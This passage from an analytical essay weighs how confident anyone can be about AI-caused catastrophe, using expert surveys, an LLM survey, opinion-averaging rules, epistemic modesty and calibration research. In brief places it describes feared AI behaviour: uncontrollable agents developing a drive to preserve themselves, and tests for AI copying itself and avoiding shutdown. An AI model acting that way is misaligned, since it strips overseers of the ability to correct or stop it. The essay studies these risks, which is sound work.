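| Chance of catastrophe on the rival view | Its maximum weight, for 90% overall | Its maximum weight, for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 44% | 16.7% |

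Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe can find a rival view almost as credible as the pessimistic one if the rival makes catastrophe 80 percent likely. They have to nearly dismiss a rival that makes it 10 percent likely, and lowering that figure to a tenth of one percent hardly changes how little weight the rival may have. Moderates therefore only need to show that a view on which catastrophe is fairly unlikely deserves a one in ten chance of being right, not that catastrophe is very unlikely.

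This limit applies to the combined weight of all rival worldviews. If three of them each imply a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and each has a 4 percent chance of being right, the overall probability of catastrophe falls to 87 percent.

People usually report probabilities that already allow for being wrong. A moderate who says 10 percent may think there is a one-in-ten chance that the pessimists are right and almost no danger otherwise. Using that 10 percent as the rival view's estimate would count the pessimists' view twice. But removing the overlap leaves a rival estimate of about 0.2 percent, which lowers the limit on the rival view's weight only from 9.1 to 8.2 percent.

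### Who disagrees

Few AI researchers put the probability of catastrophe near 90 percent. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some of them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle nine-tenths of the answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, so only about one respondent in twenty answered above 70.

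These answers are not very reliable. Only 15 percent of the researchers who received the survey took it. Another group was asked only about human inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent, although losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although occupations consist of tasks.

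The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question, asked of people at a Harvard event before it began. These people had chosen to attend an event about the subject, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, experts estimated the chance that, at some point before 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These figures are hard to compare with the others because they include catastrophes short of extinction and exclude a loss of control that kills no one. Still, even assuming rapid progress,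 the median estimate was far from near-certainty.

Pessimists can answer that most of these people have never studied the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, offers some support for this. The experts' answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5, safety researchers rated the claim about turning AI off 1.3 on average, while academics rated it 2.9.

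In Field's sample, the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Sixty-three percent of the sample knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will all tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation. Someone who has never encountered an argument can't have found a flaw in it, so their low estimate is weak evidence against it. But the pattern may also be due to people studying the argument because they found it convincing, while others moved on to different work. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship program.

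A better test is whether skeptics change their minds after studying the case. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and the concerned participants were specialists. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would settle their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and by the end could summarize the other side's arguments well.

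The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Some of the concerned participants who changed their estimates attributed this to growing attention from policymakers, not to anything the skeptics had told them. Failing to converge isn't unusual in such projects. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 percent of the responses from scholars who had worked with an opponent reported a change of belief.

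The two groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both gave around a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median forecast was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. They differed over speed. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

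Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to starting assumptions that have little to do with AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that arriving humans often wiped out less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on.

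This makes it hard to dismiss all dissent as ignorance, because these skeptics learned the argument and still gave a figure almost a thousand times lower than the pessimists'. Their definition of catastrophe explains a little of the gap, since it covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years but not a loss of control that leaves civilization standing. The concerned group is a bigger problem for near-certainty, because its members accepted much of the pessimists' reasoning and their median was still only 20 percent. Someone who gave the skeptics no weight and deferred entirely to this group would still hold a moderate view.

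### What language models answer

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each setting (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The answers researchers gave in the 2023 survey varied five times as much. Almost all the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

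Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training companies use to shape a model's behavior.

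A standard formula shows how little such an average can add. If n estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A collection of 241 models is equivalent to 2.0 independent opinions if the correlation between them is 0.5, and to 1.1 if it is 0.9. Nobody knows the real correlation, because nobody knows the true probability.

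More expensive models produced higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive, a pattern that is harder to explain as an echo. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so if the trend reflects better understanding, it favors more worry. But price is a rough measure of ability, newer models did not produce higher estimates than older ones, and 13 percent is still closer to the moderates' estimates than to the pessimists'.

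### Two ways to average

Different rules for combining opinions can give very different answers. Suppose one person says 99 percent and another says 5 percent. Their plain average is 52 percent. A common alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 19, so the result is √(99 ÷ 19), or about 2.28 to 1, which is a probability of about 70 percent.

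This rule makes near-certainty much easier to defend. If the probability of catastrophe is 98 percent on the pessimistic view and 10 percent on the rival view, the rival can have 28 percent of the weight and the combined probability will still be 90 percent. For a combined probability of 95 percent, the rival can have nearly 16 percent of the weight. With the plain average, the limits were 9.1 and 3.4 percent.

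The geometric mean does not always help the pessimists, because it gives extra influence to whoever is closest to 0 or 100 percent. If the rival says one in a million instead of 10 percent, and the two views get equal weight, the plain average is 49 percent but the geometric mean of odds gives 0.7 percent. For the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, whose estimates were 20 and 0.12 percent, the plain average is about 10 percent and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 percent. The rule also fails when anyone is completely sure. Some of the AI researchers answered 0 percent and others answered 100, so their odds have no geometric mean.

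The usual argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their views are averaged. Suppose the people at 99 and 5 percent both learn something that they agree is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming. Multiplying each person's odds by ten also multiplies the geometric mean by ten. With a plain average of probabilities, the order changes the result. Averaging first and then updating gives 92 percent, but updating each person first and then averaging gives 67.

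The mismatch disappears if the weights change as well. The person at 99 percent thought the evidence was much more likely to turn up than the person at 5 percent did, so when it appears, the first person's weight should rise from 50 to about 87 percent. With the new weights, the plain average also gives 92 percent either way. When the weights are the chances that each worldview is right, the laws of probability require the plain average, so the stricter limits apply to a person's own final estimate.

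Neither rule is right for people who hold different pieces of evidence. If two people start at even odds, and independent clues raise each person's estimate to 70 percent, combining the clues gives 84 percent. A crowd of moderately worried people could justify near-certainty in this way, but they would need separate evidence, and most people who worry about AI have read the same arguments.

### Whether to defer to other people

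These rules are for combining opinions once each has a weight. Yudkowsky and Soares know that most informed people disagree with them, but they give those people's opinions far less weight than their own. Whether they may do this is a question about *epistemic modesty*, the practice of moving one's beliefs toward those of others who are equally well placed to judge.

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, defends a strong form of this view, in which a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally capable person. The main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a full discussion, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent, and over thousands of such trees the outsider would do better than someone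 who always sided with Adam. Adam knows everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so he should say 60 percent too.

Adam may protest that this ignores his excellent reasons. Lewis replies that Adam's 80 percent already reflects them, so giving it extra weight would count them twice. Someone who thinks the experts are biased has to explain why they are less biased themselves, since most biases affect amateurs too. Someone who believes they have a decisive new argument can publish it, and if the experts don't change their minds, it was probably less decisive than it seemed. MIRI's staff have been publishing their arguments for two decades, and surveys of AI researchers still produce a median of 5 percent.

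Lewis wants people to keep thinking for themselves, but to distinguish what seems true by their own lights from what they believe all things considered. They can then keep developing an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably wrong. This is close to Ngo's distinction between two ways of reporting a probability. A modest pessimist could report a 98 percent chance of catastrophe by their own lights and a 20 percent chance all things considered.

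A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann also supports modesty. He proved that two perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and both know each other's conclusions and rationality. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. It clearly fails for the skeptics and the concerned group, who disagreed about how the world usually changes even before they considered AI.

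Yudkowsky argued against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*. *Book review* (2017) loosely sums up this modesty as "reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person". Part of the book argues that experts can all be wrong in institutions where nobody gains by getting the right answer, and that an outsider who understands the incentives can sometimes tell where the experts are wrong.

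Yudkowsky also thinks modesty requires people to ignore what they know about their own reasoning. Someone who has learned probability theory and practiced avoiding common errors would have to describe themselves only as "a person who thinks their methods are good" and assume they are as reliable as the average person who fits that description, including cranks. By the same rule, the first superintelligence would have to conclude that it was a patient in a psychiatric hospital, because everyone who had previously believed they were a superintelligence was mistaken. Someone wide awake would have to allow about a one-in-three chance of being asleep, because people who are dreaming rarely realize it.

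He also asks why the modest don't believe in God, as most people do. If they may reject the majority's view there, they are already using their own judgment about when to defer. Lewis does partly defer, giving theism a 10 percent chance because some very able people believe, though believers mostly learned their religion from one another and so their number counts for little. Deciding which opinions are independent and whose expertise is relevant still takes a good deal of personal judgment, and Lewis concedes that this can become very hard. In the early 1940s, for example, experts on explosives would have denied that a bomb thousands of times stronger was coming, while the physicists working on one knew better.

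AI presents the same difficulty, because the relevant experts could be the people who build AI, the people who study its dangers or the people with the best forecasting records. Strong modesty gives a different answer for each group, but none of the groups surveyed here has an average estimate near 90 percent, so a pessimist has to reject strong modesty.

Yudkowsky's criticisms make that reasonable, but they don't establish how much weight a particular rival deserves. Yudkowsky decides this case by case. After losing a long argument with a colleague about how to teach a course, he began to hesitate before disagreeing with her, because she had been right when he had judged, in his usual way, that she was wrong. On AI, a pessimist can discount a researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence. It is much harder to justify giving less than 9 percent weight to everyone who knows the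 argument well and rejects its conclusion, a group that includes Christiano, Carlsmith and Shlegeris.

### Whether evidence can choose between worldviews

People with different starting beliefs normally come to agree as evidence accumulates. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that this won't happen with AI catastrophe. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at about the same figure from the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical even though nobody has watched it happen, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and every new observation narrows the estimate.

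With AI, the mechanism itself is in dispute. The essay illustrates this with two frameworks. In one, based loosely on Yudkowsky's writing, a misaligned superintelligence is the natural result of building powerful AI. In the other, based on a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, building it is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. Both frameworks are compatible with everything that has happened so far, because catastrophe hasn't come yet and neither implies that it should have. If both predicted the record equally well, Bayes' rule would leave the odds between them unchanged.

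The conclusion then depends entirely on the starting odds. According to the essay, these odds vary with the concepts a person thinks in. The essay compares a framework to a programming language. In an idealized theory of learning, hypotheses that can be expressed by shorter programs start with higher probabilities, and each extra *bit* (binary digit) halves the probability. The same idea may need a longer program in one language than in another.

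Averaging over many hypotheses avoids a choice between two extremes, but according to the essay, the result is unstable when a change of language lengthens all the high-risk hypotheses and shortens all the low-risk ones. Suppose that catastrophe is 95 percent likely in the high-risk group and 5 percent likely in the low-risk group. If a language makes the high-risk group three bits shorter than the low-risk group, the high-risk group starts with 8 to 1 odds in its favor, and the total chance of catastrophe is 85 percent. If another language makes it three bits longer, the total is 15 percent. An advantage of a little over four bits brings the total above 90 percent. Each average is valid, but it mostly reflects the choice of language.

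Even dramatic new evidence may not help, because the two sides can interpret it in opposite ways. When a new AI finds many security flaws in software, one side concludes that AI is growing more capable faster than people are learning to control it, and the other concludes that governments will finally take the danger seriously. The White House accord and OpenAI's canceled release are examples.

The essay also argues that any practical test for catastrophe must misjudge some possible futures, because humanity might always recover later and so no finite stretch of history can prove that a loss is *permanent*. This is correct, but it barely weakens the case for a figure like 90 percent, because the proof shows only that the error can't be zero, and the error could still be small. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by counting a collapse that lasts a million years as a catastrophe,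 and few people would change their estimate much if the limit were two million.

The argument about evidence is more serious, and a reader of the essay challenged it with an analogy. If intelligent aliens on a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could work out what would happen from their general knowledge of physics. The reader argued that we likewise have plenty of evidence today about algorithms, economics and politics that bears on AI catastrophe. The essay's author replied that the aliens would at least agree about the mechanism, and that if two hypotheses predict the same present-day facts, we can't use those facts to choose between them.

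That answer assumes what it needs to show. Evidence can't decide between two hypotheses that make identical predictions, but the actual worldviews differ in some of their predictions, which is why Christiano and Yudkowsky could bet against each other on AI's progress in mathematics. People who think training only hides bad behavior should also expect improved test scores to collapse in unfamiliar situations more often than people who think training can fix it do. Experiments on existing systems can test these predictions.

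Small differences in likelihood also add up. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic view and a rival equal weight, then makes thirteen independent observations, each 1.2 times more likely on the pessimistic view. The rival's weight falls to 8.5 percent, low enough for a total probability of catastrophe of 90 percent. Observations that favored the rival would raise its weight in the same way.

The evidence does support the essay on how fast this is likely to happen. The essay proposes that opponents break the deadlock by agreeing in advance on an observable warning sign and on what it would mean if the sign appeared. The 2023 collaboration had already tried something similar. One of its best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding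 would make the skeptics more worried, and a negative one would make the concerned group less worried. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the median pair of participants' 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points, or about 5 percent. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising one could narrow the gap more.

The two groups also mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The skeptics were looking for lethal technologies or an AI actually seeking power, while the concerned group was looking for progress in alignment. Evidence that changed one group's views would often not change the other's.

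Contrary to the essay, we can in principle use evidence short of catastrophe to choose between worldviews. But the essay is probably right that the evidence available this decade will leave a lot of room for disagreement. To justify giving rival views less than 9 percent of the weight, a pessimist has to name past events that would be unlikely if those views were true, not just show that the record so far is consistent with pessimism.

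Some writers conclude that nobody should give a single figure. One commenter on *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* proposes a range that is wider for events with less precedent. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly recommends that analysts describe uncertainty in other ways besides probabilities. Someone who gives between 5 and 40 percent of the weight to a rival view with an estimate of 10 percent, and the rest to a view with an estimate of 98 percent, would report a range from 63 to 94 percent. For that range to count as near-certainty, its lower end would have to be above 90 percent, so even the highest weight the person considers reasonable for the rival view could be no more than 9 percent.

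## How often people who are nearly sure turn out right

Anyone who gives rival views less than a tenth of the weight is relying heavily on their own judgment, and moderates object that people who feel nearly sure are often wrong. We have no record of AI catastrophes to test this against, but researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of confident judgments on other subjects and counted how many were right. Those counts suggest that a claim made with 95 percent confidence and no supporting argument is less than 95 percent likely to be true, though it is harder to say whether this applies to the pessimists.

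### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure a person's calibration by grouping the person's forecasts by stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. The table shows 100 forecasts by an invented forecaster.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

This forecaster is well calibrated at 60 percent, slightly overconfident at 80 and badly overconfident at 95. The four misses among the 20 forecasts at 95 percent could be bad luck, but if the forecasts were independent, a perfectly calibrated person would miss four or more less than 2 percent of the time.

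A standard measure squares the gap in each group and averages the squares, weighted by the number of forecasts:

[40 × (0.60 − 0.60)² + 40 × (0.80 − 0.75)² + 20 × (0.95 − 0.80)²] ÷ 100 = 0.0055

A perfect score is zero. The 20 most confident forecasts account for about four-fifths of this forecaster's total.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without having any insight. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything useful. Researchers therefore also use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, while a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasting 90 percent instead of 50 percent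 improves the score by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.56 if it doesn't, so one miss cancels the gain from more than two successes.

### What became of very confident claims

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. According to a summary, *Expert Political judgment*, he asked each expert to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. A review of his later book *Superforecasting* reports that 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27 percent of their "sure things" failed to happen.

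Claims of certainty came true only 73 percent of the time. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so an expert who was 97 percent sure had to round up to certainty, but that rounding is too small to explain the gap. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that specialty, years of experience and even access to classified information made no difference to accuracy, and that many experts dismissed their worst errors as near misses.

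Tetlock found that thinking style did matter. People who draw on many small, sometimes conflicting ideas, whom he called *foxes*, were better calibrated than people who apply one big idea to everything, whom he called *hedgehogs*. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. The pessimists explain nearly every development in AI with one theory, so a critic could call them hedgehogs. That alone wouldn't show they are wrong, because some big ideas are correct and Tetlock's result is an average over many people and subjects.

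Laboratory studies use questions with known answers, such as whether the Suez Canal is longer than the Panama Canal. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to moderately difficult questions are usually right about 75 percent of the time. The gap depends on how hard the questions are. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were 65 percent confident on average but right 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. On easier questions the gap closed, and people who got more than 80 percent right were often too cautious.

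In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found the same overconfidence among physicists. They compared old measurements of physical constants, including the speed of light, with later and better values, and found that physicists had tended to state margins of error that were too narrow.

Some groups do much better. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1981 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, found that experienced weather forecasters were "quite well calibrated". They state probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained.

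Amateur forecasters of world events can be right nearly as often as they expect to be. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three years of the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped run in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Its 2,860 forecasters made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. On average they were 65.4 percent confident and were right 63.3 percent of the time. One hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, and trained teams had almost none.

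Their most confident forecasts were the least well calibrated. Events they called 95 percent likely happened 90 percent of the time, and those they called certain happened 84 percent of the time. Forecasts above 95 percent were generally no more accurate than those between 86 and 95 percent, and they were especially inaccurate when made long before the answer was due.

| Who | Claim | Came true | Wait for the answer |
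|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | "Sure thing" | about 73% | mostly 1 to 5 years |
| Laboratory subjects | 90% sure | about 75% | none |
| Good Judgment Project | 95% sure | 90% | usually under a year |
| Good Judgment Project | Certain | 84% | usually under a year |

These project figures cover all participants, not only the superforecasters. By 2026, AI systems were among the best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a contest on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objects that the July comparison left out the discussion and updating that superforecasters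 normally rely on.

We can't yet settle the dispute over AI catastrophe by asking AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people still need to learn how these systems' success declines on less traditional questions. Whether humans will permanently lose control is among the least traditional questions they could be asked.

### Correcting a stated probability

Suppose people of a certain kind are right 80 percent of the time when they say they are 95 percent sure. A listener who knows only that such a person is 95 percent sure of a claim should be about 80 percent sure of it. This lowers the odds in the claim's favor from 19:1 to 4:1.

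By this standard, a person's near-certainty alone rarely justifies near-certainty in the listener. Even in the Good Judgment Project, where forecasters had practice, scoring and short deadlines, forecasts made with 95 percent confidence were right 90 percent of the time, and those made with complete certainty were right 84 percent of the time.

Lowering a stated probability to correct for overconfidence is fair when the listener has little besides the number to go on, and when the speaker and the question resemble those in the data. It is fair for the person Sempere met, who had done badly on a calibration test and put AI doom at 96 percent. A reader who has studied the pessimists' argument has more to go on. If that reader has already lowered the figure because the argument may be flawed, lowering it again for overconfidence would count some of the same doubt twice.

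Pessimists may answer that they have already allowed for error in their figures, as Soares did in 2022. This is only a partial defense, because Tetlock's experts could also allow for their own mistakes before they called something a sure thing, and more than a quarter of their sure things still didn't happen. Pessimists who want to be treated as an exception have to show that they allow for error better than confident people usually do, ideally with a record of scored forecasts.

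The size of the correction depends on what happens when a confident judgment turns out to be worthless. Claims made at 95 percent would come true 80 percent of the time if two-thirds of them deserved the figure and the other third were no better than tossing a coin:

(2/3 × 0.95) + (1/3 × 0.50) = 0.80

If a pessimist's judgment about AI is worthless, the chance of catastrophe is not necessarily 50 percent. If we assume it is 1 percent in that case, the corrected overall figure is 64 percent. If we assume it is 80 percent, because failure is the default, the corrected figure is 90 percent. We can therefore use calibration data to estimate how often confident people are wrong, but not how likely catastrophe is if the pessimists are wrong.

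Very low estimates need correcting too, since 15 percent of the events that Tetlock's experts had more or less ruled out happened anyway. We can't apply that rate directly to a skeptic who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance, because Tetlock's questions had three possible outcomes, so an outcome picked at random had about a one-in-three chance of happening.

Combined forecasts sometimes need the opposite correction. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock recommends making a combined estimate more extreme the more diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are. In a chapter, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's victory to finding ways to push probabilities toward 0 and 1 faster than its rivals. When pessimists rely on the same arguments, their agreement justifies little of this adjustment.

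### Whether the record applies

Most of these data come from questions whose outcomes were known within a few years. Good Judgment Project questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers during that time. A pessimist might say this record is irrelevant to a forecast about superintelligence.

Moore and colleagues point out that Tetlock's overconfident experts lacked clear and timely feedback, training in probability, practice, and rewards for accuracy. People who forecast AI catastrophe mostly lack these things too. Frequent feedback should make people better calibrated, so its absence is a reason to trust the pessimists less.

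Longer-range forecasts that can be scored are harder to find. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, reviewed old long-range predictions and found many too vague to score. But *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers or to have their borders change.

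When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a country a better than even chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. On borders, the two groups were wrong 24 and 27 percent of the time. These results include every forecast above 50 percent, so they don't show how often nearly certain forecasts came true. The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Still, only 12 percent of the nuclear questions had ended in a change after 25 years, so the proliferation specialists clearly knew something, and long-range forecasting isn't hopeless where specialists understand the causes.

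Another objection is that 90 percent isn't an extreme probability. People are rightly more than 99 percent sure of many things, for instance that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Calibration studies leave most of these out, because researchers choose questions whose answers aren't obvious. The sponsor of the Good Judgment Project's tournament excluded events that it thought had less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of happening. Claims made at 95 percent would probably turn out true much more often if studies covered everything a person believes.

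Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is probably one of the hard questions, where overconfidence is greatest, because people who know the argument well disagree sharply about its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares call their conditional claim an easy call. But Tetlock's experts presumably also found it easy to predict the events they considered sure things, and about a quarter of those events did not happen.

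The blogger komponisto rejects this use of track records altogether in *Advancing Certainty*. The post responds to Yudkowsky, who doubted that he could make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He therefore hesitated to put the risk from this particle accelerator as low as one in a million.

Komponisto thinks the image of a million statements is misleading. Anyone who spent months making statements on one subject after another would get tired and slip up, but this has nothing to do with the evidence about the collider. Komponisto suggests imagining that you program your model of the world into a computer, feed in the data from thousands of cases and read off the probabilities. In this view, a probability measures the strength of the evidence, not a feeling of confidence. The model should include the chance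 that it is wrong, and like any other belief, this needs a reason. "Science has been wrong before" isn't enough once people have found and corrected the old mistakes.

Readers of the post replied that human reasoning is prone to error. One argued that someone who makes one mistake in every 100,000 calculations shouldn't assign probabilities below one in 100,000. Komponisto agreed that experiments on overconfidence should make a physicist somewhat less confident, but found it absurd that they should raise the estimated chance of a marble statue waving its arm to one in a hundred.

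This is a good argument against correcting every probability by the same amount. The physicist's figure comes from a tested theory and a calculation, while the data on trivia questions come from people who were guessing. But calibration still matters for komponisto's imaginary computer. We would want to know how many of its thousands of verdicts were wrong, and a tireless computer running a bad model would get many wrong.

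People also have to find a model's mistakes before they can correct it. Weather forecasters find theirs by the next morning. Pessimists can test parts of their model on today's AI systems, but no result has yet shown whether their probability of catastrophe is too high. People who forecast complicated events without feedback have a documented tendency to be overconfident, which gives pessimists the kind of reason for doubt that komponisto asks for.

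### What forecasts about AI can test

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent.

The superforecasters' records are a reason to take them seriously, but they consist mostly of questions about the near future. Checking whether a forecaster's estimates of 0.38 percent are calibrated would take thousands of such estimates, because even a thousand should produce only about four events. One participant complained afterward that few people there seemed to know much about machine learning and that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype.

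Later evidence goes against that suspicion. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

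| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
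| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row includes a clear case of misplaced confidence. Todd had been 93 percent sure that AI would not solve such a problem by December 2027, though he expected faster progress than most people did.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were nearly exact on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and much too low on a cybersecurity test. An older analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by 2021, which Open Philanthropy (2023) cites, found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

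A forecast of catastrophe depends on much more than fast AI progress. AI also has to be hard to align, people have to fail to correct it, and it has to be able to defeat them. The surprises of 2025 and 2026 therefore don't prove the pessimists right, even though many of the people who dismissed their fears also dismissed the speed of progress. In Todd's scoring, AI company leaders did better than any other group, and their estimates of catastrophe are well below 90 percent. If being accurate about progress made someone an authority on catastrophe, that would favor Amodei's 10 to 25 percent over Soares's figure.

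Faster progress could also raise or lower the estimate. It leaves less time for alignment research, but it may give researchers stronger AI assistants, and it alarms governments sooner. It weakens any low estimate that relied on powerful AI being many decades away. It has less effect on the case made by the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, who already expected very capable AI this century and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

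The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong. Suppose a pessimist gives catastrophe a 90 percent chance over 30 years, with the same risk each year. On that view, there is still a 79 percent chance of getting through the first three years without one, so three such years are only weak evidence that there is no danger. If the danger begins only when someone builds a superintelligence, the years before that are even weaker evidence.

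Tetlock and colleagues' study shows how misleading such a record can be. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If someone had, the specialists' score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters who give a rare disaster the lowest probability score best until it happens, and if the disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to revise the scores.

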